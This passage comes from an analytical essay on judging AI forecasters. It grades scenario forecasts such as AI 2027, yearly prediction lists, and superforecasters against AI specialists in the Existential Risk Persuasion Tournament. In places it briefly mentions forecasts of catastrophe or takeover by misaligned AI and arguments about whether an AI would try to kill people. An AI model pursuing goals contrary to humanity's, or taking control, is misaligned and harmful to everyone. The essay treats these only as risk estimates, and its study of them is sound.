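For 20 AI questions with a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent questions, m, is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the 20 questions would be worth 6.9 independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will vary between sets of questions.

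One surprise in the general pace of AI progress can therefore make a whole school of thought look skilled or foolish. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had expected it to be slower. The main exceptions were AI company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. During those months, people who habitually expect fast progress were right on many questions at once. If progress had stalled, the sceptics would have been right on those questions instead.

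Forecasters also change their minds together. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi, describes how the AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others moved their timelines earlier after one METR report. If AI progress is fast in 2027, they will all look right, but that will be weaker evidence than if they had revised their timelines independently.

A record is worth more if it covers several kinds of outcome, since forecasts can be too high for one and too low for another. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much of a public issue AI would become, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). Someone who got all three right would have shown more skill than someone who got three benchmarks right.

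### Five tests

These problems suggest what to check before giving a record much weight:

1. The forecaster published each prediction before the outcome and gave a date for it.
2. The wording is specific enough that two strangers would grade it the same way.
3. The record is complete, so misses count as well as hits.
4. Somebody else did the scoring.
5. The forecaster did better than a simple baseline, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing unusual happens this year".

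Few AI forecasts pass all five. Sarma and colleagues list resolved forecasts among the things that AGI forecasting lacks.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reduced each one to a single date. More than a third of the dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. This method can assess a group even if each member made only one prediction. It also shows how outcomes are correlated, because the absence of human-level AI by 2000 refuted everyone who had expected it before then.

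Arb Research, a consultancy, scored the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness and rated its difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for things that no existing trend pointed to. Multiplying the two gives less credit for easy predictions that came true. Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, and their average correctness score was 0.82 out of 2. The difficulty rating is a weak substitute for a baseline because graders know what happened, and outcomes tend to look more predictable in hindsight.

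### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predates the events it predicts, and because it is a single document, a grader can check all of it. In early 2025, one reader graded it on Arb's scale and found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that were right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and was mostly intuitive, and some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building".

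In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that training runs would cost over $100 million and that revenue in 2023 would be enough to pay for them. He also foresaw that developers would shift their focus from bigger models to letting models work for longer before answering, often in teams. He predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China two years too late, in 2024, and expected the chip shortage to ease when it in fact got worse. His largest miss was predicting that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological camps with their own technology.

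If enough people make predictions, some will be right by luck. Many people name a year for AGI, but Kokotajlo points out that few write out a whole story, so his essay is unlikely to be the luckiest of a thousand. But many of his correct predictions are steps in one chain. Models that predict text led to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to agents, and each step made the next more likely. Kokotajlo says he worked out the order by asking what the obvious next step was and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His record is a good reason to listen to him about the next technical steps, but a weaker reason to trust him on how governments and the public will react, where he made his largest mistake. The risk from AI also depends on those reactions.

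His second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025 and contains many more numbers. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares its first year with reality. The main result is a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In its simplest form, the pace is the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, after two months, and OpenAI's was at that level in October, after six. Two divided by six gives a pace of about a third for that item.

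The Project graded 15 numerical predictions, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories. The result was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which the Project reports as roughly 65%. In July 2026 it revised the figure to "more like 75%".

The result depends on the weights. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If all 15 count equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The Project prefers to average the categories because it is less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how fast computing power will grow. That seems reasonable, and it makes the predictions look less accurate than equal weighting does.

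The choice also changes the forecast, because the Project uses the pace to correct its dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With 0.75, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. When the Project allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, its estimate for the 65% pace becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030.

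The AI Futures Project graded itself, so it also had to decide what it had predicted. The time horizons that METR measured grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the Project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the Project had originally published, which contained an error. The grade for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had checked the grading, the Project explained that this was mostly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A randomised trial by METR had since found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about as high as it had originally believed uplift was in early 2025. The 17% therefore combines an error in the starting point with any error in the predicted speed of growth,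 and that speed may have been nearly right.

It is harder to say what score the authors should have got. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore expected reality to move more slowly than the scenario, so 65% is less of a failure than it sounds. For some items, comparison with a forecast of no change is a tougher test. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real figure was 74.5%, so predicting no change would have been closer. The scenario did well on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for the leading company, when OpenAI's actual figure was about $20 billion.

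The grader's choice of measurement can matter more than any of this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks staff give to AI. The tasks AI completes there are far shorter than in the scenario, and Naam finds the gap widened between June and October 2026. The scenario can be on schedule by METR's test tasks but far behind by Naam's data, so its authors would need to have said in advance which measurement they meant.

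Nobody has found a way to grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems share human goals. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "the model was aligned" can't be marked wrong until something goes wrong. The pace score therefore covers how fast AI is improving, but not the mismatch between AI and human goals that leads to catastrophe in the scenario.

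Counting correct predictions can also hide a single error that makes the forecast wrong. According to Alexander's review of the Biological Anchors model, Ajeya Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but she had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one, so the forecast was far too slow even though two of its three inputs were good.

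The 2025 survey is a clearer test of the AI Futures Project's staff, because 413 people answered the same questions. Jonas Vollmer (10th), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Kokotajlo (41st) all finished in the top tenth. However, the Project named only staff who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland, who also works there, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own rank anonymous. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy did not favour either long-range view, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

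### Yearly lists

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each edition grades the previous edition's predictions, so every prediction has a date and none is left out. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. That is 48% fully right, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The latest year was worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

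The reasons given for each grade show how generous a self-grader can be. One prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth, and the report counted a hit. It also counted a hit for a prediction that AI agents would surpass humans in large, rich game environments, citing two systems that "make progress in this direction". A third prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. The next year's edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit, citing reports that OpenAI's chief executive was raising money. Counting these three as misses would lower the share of full hits from 48% to 43%.

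Without stated probabilities, it is hard to know whether even 48% is good, because being right half the time is impressive only if the predictions were bold. At least five of the 69 predictions said that things would stay much as they were, for instance that Nvidia's challengers would not weaken its position. Four of those were hits and the fifth was a partial hit. Of the other 64 predictions, 29 were fully right and 23 were wrong, so someone who had simply answered "no" to all of them would not have been far behind.

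That baseline matters most for sceptics, who often predict that something won't happen. Marcus (2025) made 25 predictions for 2025, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he reports that 16 of the 17 he had labelled "high confidence" were correct. He published the list in advance, and some of it was specific, such as the prediction that no system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Other predictions depend on words such as "reliable", and the 16 out of 17 leaves out the eight predictions he was less confident about.

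Marcus's first prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025. He was right and Elon Musk was wrong, since Musk had guessed that AI smarter than any single human would exist by the end of that year. But *AI 2027* did not forecast AGI in 2025 either. If Marcus gave it a 1% chance and *AI 2027* gave it 3%, the outcome is little evidence about which is the better forecaster. Most of his other predictions would also come true in any year without a revolution in AI, so their outcomes are correlated. Seventeen questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones.

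Marcus got 16 of his 17 predictions right for a year that falls largely within the period when, by Todd's count, nearly everyone underestimated AI. Both results can be true because a list of things AI won't do within twelve months can be almost entirely correct without measuring how fast AI is progressing.

A better test from his 2026 list is the prediction that AI would be an issue in the American midterm elections. The State of AI Report found that opposition to data centres had become a campaign issue by the autumn and that critics had won primaries. He also wrote that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but he added that valuations might rise before they fell, so no change in valuations during 2026 could have refuted him.

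In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt tried to grade Marcus's whole output by having two AI models assess 2,218 testable claims from posts written between 2022 and 2026. This avoids both selective memory and self-grading. But Marcus often repeats his main points, so the claims amount to far fewer than 2,218 independent pieces of evidence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, made a list of dated predictions in 2018 and reviews it every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is a recent review. Returning to the same list keeps his wrong predictions in view, although he too grades himself.

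A grader can also commit in advance to what would change a verdict. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fall behind), two open and two too early to judge. The scorecard lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later. An "on track" verdict is still a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a hit yet.

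Stating probabilities would fix much of what is wrong with these lists. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that AI has about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If AI manages four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, the Brier score is 0.16, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if AI moves faster than expected and manages all ten, the score is 0.34, the same as if it manages none. A single surprise about the pace of progress could therefore give a careful forecaster a worse score than always saying 50%, so it would take several years of such lists to judge the forecaster.

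## Superforecasters and AI specialists compared

Judging a single forecaster can take years of scored predictions, so people often rely on a group's reputation instead. In debates about AI risk, those groups are usually superforecasters and AI specialists.

### What superforecasters had shown before AI

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, separate three claims behind superforecasters' reputation: that top forecasters beat the public, simple statistical models, and experts. They were 99% confident of the first claim and 95% confident of the second. They call the first almost trivial, since people who enter forecasting tournaments follow current affairs more closely than most and try harder. They found surprisingly few studies of the third claim, which is the one that matters here. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally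 well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%.

The best-known evidence for the third claim is that superforecasters supposedly beat US intelligence analysts, who could read classified reports, by 30%. The study usually cited for this, led by Seth Goldstein of IARPA, compared two groups whose forecasts were also combined in different ways. The Good Judgment Project used its best statistical method, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The analysts used a prediction market, in which they apparently traded very little. When the Project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of their forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

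Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Project, accepts much of this. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work there, put the combined forecasts 34.7% ahead of the analysts' market on 139 questions. But they confirm that the forecasts came from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The closest evidence comes from the following year, when a market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the statistical combination. Warren Hatch, also of Good Judgment, objected that most of the research Leech and Yagudin reviewed didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using both groups together. This is a fair objection to using the review as evidence against superforecasters, but there is still little evidence for the third claim.

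The analysts may not count as experts either. A commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise would help more in a technical field such as machine learning, though they were only 40% confident. They suggested finding machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, then selecting those who prove good at it.

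### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the organisers, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so she has probably swapped the two totals. The experts worked on several kinds of catastrophe, and the tournament's findings about AI specialists come from only about 30 of them.

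According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants worked through four stages, first forecasting alone, then discussing the questions within their own group, and finally working in mixed teams. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded once those years had passed. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted both groups' answers. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

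These are the median estimates for AI. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
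| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Some secondary accounts give different figures from the organisers'. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a forum post about the results, lists the specialists' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 as 3.9%, but the organisers' table lists it as 3%, based on 29 people's forecasts.

The specialists' extinction estimate is 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. The relative gap is widest for the earliest date, but humanity's survival to 2030 won't help anyone choose between the groups, because both considered it almost certain.

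In their written arguments, participants who gave low estimates stressed that killing everybody would be difficult in practice, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Participants who gave high estimates answered that an AI might improve itself until new methods became available, and that it might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand control of critical systems to AI.

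In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, and comparatively little is about whether it will arrive. This is only approximate, because at most 23 specialists replied and the follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause.

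Participants and organisers have different explanations for why the discussions changed so few minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59). In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions where they did not risk an embarrassing result soon. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

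McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts, across all fields, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from some people who study AI risk and were willing to spend months arguing about it, and it may well be higher than a typical AI researcher's estimate.

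The organisers also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Knowledge of AI can't explain that, so part of the difference between individuals' estimates probably comes from a general tendency to see the world as more or less dangerous.

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the five best-scoring specialists and 0.088% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters. This would favour the low estimates if this skill were a sign of accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether it is. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts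 with each other. Both groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of forecaster. In a public survey accompanying the tournament, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of a percentage. One of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because the experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

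Which group a funder relies on may matter less than the eightfold gap between them suggests. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which fits the first of Leech and Yagudin's claims.

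Individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. On these questions, asking many people instead of one improved accuracy over five times as much as asking the best group instead of the worst.

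The results on the AI questions look different. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The last row is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

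| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, and someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now be 98% sure that the specialists understand it better.

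But the four results are far from independent, because all of them benefited from language models improving faster than expected after 2022. If they count as a single surprise, a reasonable estimate of the evidence is the typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, which is 2.8, or about 3 to 1. Equal trust then becomes 74%. If the correlation between any two results is 0.5, the four count as 1.6 independent ones by the formula given earlier, and the evidence is about 5 to 1.

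The Olympiad question was also biased, because it could be scored by 2025 only if an AI won gold and would otherwise still be open. Without it, the ratio is 17 to 1 if the other three questions are independent and 2.6 to 1 if they reflect a single surprise, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The specialists forecast these four results better than the superforecasters did, but still poorly. Assuming the results were independent, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance would have assigned the combined outcome 31 times the probability that the specialists did.

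Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology, the reverse of the AI results. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These experts were not the AI specialists, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have been more accurate because they understand AI, or because they are generally optimistic about technology and happened to be in a field where optimism was right. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

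### Steinhardt's contest

People often cite an earlier contest as showing the reverse, that AI experts underestimate progress more than forecasters do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark predictions from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that experts "underpredicted progress even more".

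This was Steinhardt's impression in 2022, but he reversed it in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He explains that the expert "forecasts" he'd had in mind were informal hallway conversations. When AI experts made formal predictions with some money at stake, they did better than generalist forecasters. He thinks this is partly because experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly because they put in more effort.

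The second year's results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts, and the outcomes fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles, a strong result, though on only two questions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was far too low. One participant blamed less informed traders and the platform's interface, which they recalled had limited how uncertain a forecast could be.

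Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's participants, but only indirectly, because their forecasts were for 2024, not 2023. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual scores. If a group is well calibrated, the actual score should exceed its 95th percentile only 5% of the time. The Metaculus forecasts implied a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI specialists, the chances were 15% and 30%. By this measure, both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so. The two groups ranked in the same order when outcomes were scored in 2025.

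Steinhardt's results can't show whether machine learning researchers' calibration improved in the second year, because nobody recorded their predictions in the first. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless take the results to mean that the researchers improved while superforecasters didn't.

Steinhardt's account suggests why the superforecasters did badly. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed Minerva, a language model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. The specialists may have done better just because they had heard of it. If so, part of their advantage was information that the superforecasters could have learned in five minutes. Steinhardt's success also fits Leech and Yagudin's suggestion, since he knows the field and has practised calibration.

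### Does short-run accuracy favour either view of the risk?

The tournament's organisers tested whether short-run accuracy was linked to long-run views. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared each quarter's risk estimates for 2100. Correlations between accuracy and the estimates were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant.

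Even if the observed correlation is near zero, there could be a weak true correlation. About 117 superforecasters and AI specialists answered the question about extinction from AI. With that many people, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.18. With all 169 participants, the interval would be roughly −0.15 to 0.15.

Unreliable scores widen this interval further. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(ab), where a is the reliability of the accuracy scores and b the reliability of the risk estimates. The split by date in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, described earlier, implies a reliability of about 0.62 for 38 questions and 0.30 for ten, and many of the tournament's participants probably skipped some questions. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.63, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19,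 and a study of 117 people would find it statistically significant only about half the time. Dividing the interval by 0.63 to correct for this widens it to between −0.29 and 0.29.

Still, even a correlation at the edge of that range would be too weak for a funder to use in settling an eightfold disagreement. The earlier formula for comparing two people implies that the more accurate of the two would hold the lower estimate (or the higher one, depending on the sign) 59% of the time.

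The accuracy scores also cover subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a person's good forecasts on AI could be cancelled out by bad ones elsewhere. A score based only on the AI questions might well favour higher risk estimates, since the specialists forecast the benchmarks more accurately and were more worried. But it would use even fewer questions, all of which depend on the same surprise.

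Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasting. The organisers correlated short-run accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure whether those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 1% and skill carries over perfectly. The best forecasters' estimates would all be close to 1%, and the worst forecasters' estimates would be scattered above and below it. The correlation between accuracy and the estimates could then be zero, even though the best forecasters were the right people to ask. Comparing the quarters' medians wouldn't reveal the difference in spread.

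Another reason to expect a weak correlation is that people who disagreed about the risk mostly agreed about the near future, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes. If worried and unworried participants give similar forecasts for 2024, we can't use the events of 2024 to tell which group is right. This may also be why people with short and long timelines got similar scores in the 2025 survey.

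The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### The expert panel since 2025

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so they may be a poor guide to either group today. Since 2025, the Institute has put new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel's members are AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the Institute also surveys the public for comparison. It repeats some questions, so it can see who changes their mind.

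In the fourth wave (November and December 2025), the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

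The 33% score is based on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. The question also counts the best score by any model on any set of problems, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this one result doesn't show that they were off by five years.

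By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the superforecasters no longer looked like the more sceptical group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These were the median forecasts:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
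| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and almost equalled the other two forecasts. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, the long-run pace on METR's chart, it would pass eight hours in early 2027, sooner than either group's median.

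Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, with a median of 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both groups had raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters failed to predict Minerva's performance in 2022, but that is a weaker reason to discount them now that they have partly abandoned their earlier forecasts. Still, revising towards a trend once it is obvious is easier than predicting it, and the panel's results so far suggest that both groups continue to underestimate AI progress.

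The panel also expected AI systems to surpass top human forecasters "within the next few years", according to the Institute's summary of the fifth wave, published in February 2026 and quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test and that one had ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so they don't show how the new systems compare with superforecasters now. It's hard to tell whether the panel was too cautious until superforecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions.

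Biological capabilities are more closely related to the harm being forecast than programming puzzles are. The Institute also asked a panel of experts and skilled forecasters about the biological risks from language models, and both groups underestimated the models' biological capabilities. This kind of mistake could lead directly to underestimates of harm, because people who believe a dangerous ability is years away will give a low estimate of the damage it could do before then.

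Forecasters didn't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

### What the missed benchmarks mean for catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025. People disagree about whether this is a reason to distrust their low estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

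McCluskey reports that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. If so, that would have lowered both their benchmark forecasts and their risk estimates, which is a reason to distrust the risk estimates. Other forecasters with good records were more worried. In summer 2022, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, which came first in Steinhardt's comparison, was 6%, according to Astral Codex Ten. That was about three times the superforecasters' figure, and a year later it had reached 15%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. However, Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk, so its high estimate may reflect who joins as much as skill.

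Others think the record on other subjects should count most. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argues that superforecasters are significantly better at prediction than domain experts, so everyone should revise their view of the risk. This argument relies on the third of Leech and Yagudin's claims, which has the least support, and the tournament's own scoring showed no overall difference between the groups.

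The follow-up survey provides a better defence of the superforecasters. Even assuming AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was only 1%, against the specialists' 6%. So if the missed benchmarks persuaded them that AGI was certain by 2070, their estimate would rise about fourfold but still be far below the specialists'. The rest of the disagreement is about whether an AI would try to kill people and whether it could, and MATH scores are almost no evidence about either. Much of that depends on how governments and companies would react, which is closer to the superforecasters' usual subjects than to machine learning. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

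This defence has a weakness, because the 1% is also a judgement about AI. Someone who was badly wrong about what language models could do by 2024 may also have a poor idea of what an AGI could do. A date of 2070 also allows decades for safety research, and an earlier arrival would shorten that time.

How much weight the benchmarks deserve depends mainly on how likely it is that good judgement about AI progress goes with good judgement about catastrophe. Someone who starts with equal trust in both groups and treats the benchmarks as 3 to 1 evidence for the specialists would be 75% confident that the specialists understand AI progress better. If they also think there's a 30% chance that whoever understands progress better judges catastrophe better, and that otherwise the benchmarks are irrelevant to catastrophe, their trust in the specialists on catastrophe should be 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50%,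 or about 58%. Treating the benchmarks as 65 to 1 evidence raises this only to about 65%. The 30% is a guess, but with any low figure the missed benchmarks justify only a modest shift towards the specialists, even if each miss is independent evidence.

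## Using expert surveys and combining conflicting estimates

A funder who trusts AI specialists slightly more than superforecasters still has to decide which specialists to ask. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's findings about AI specialists came from only about 30 people. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands, but respondents usually answer without discussing the question, and nobody scores their answers.

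### Who answers

The research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, so they don't reflect the previous 20 months of developments in AI.

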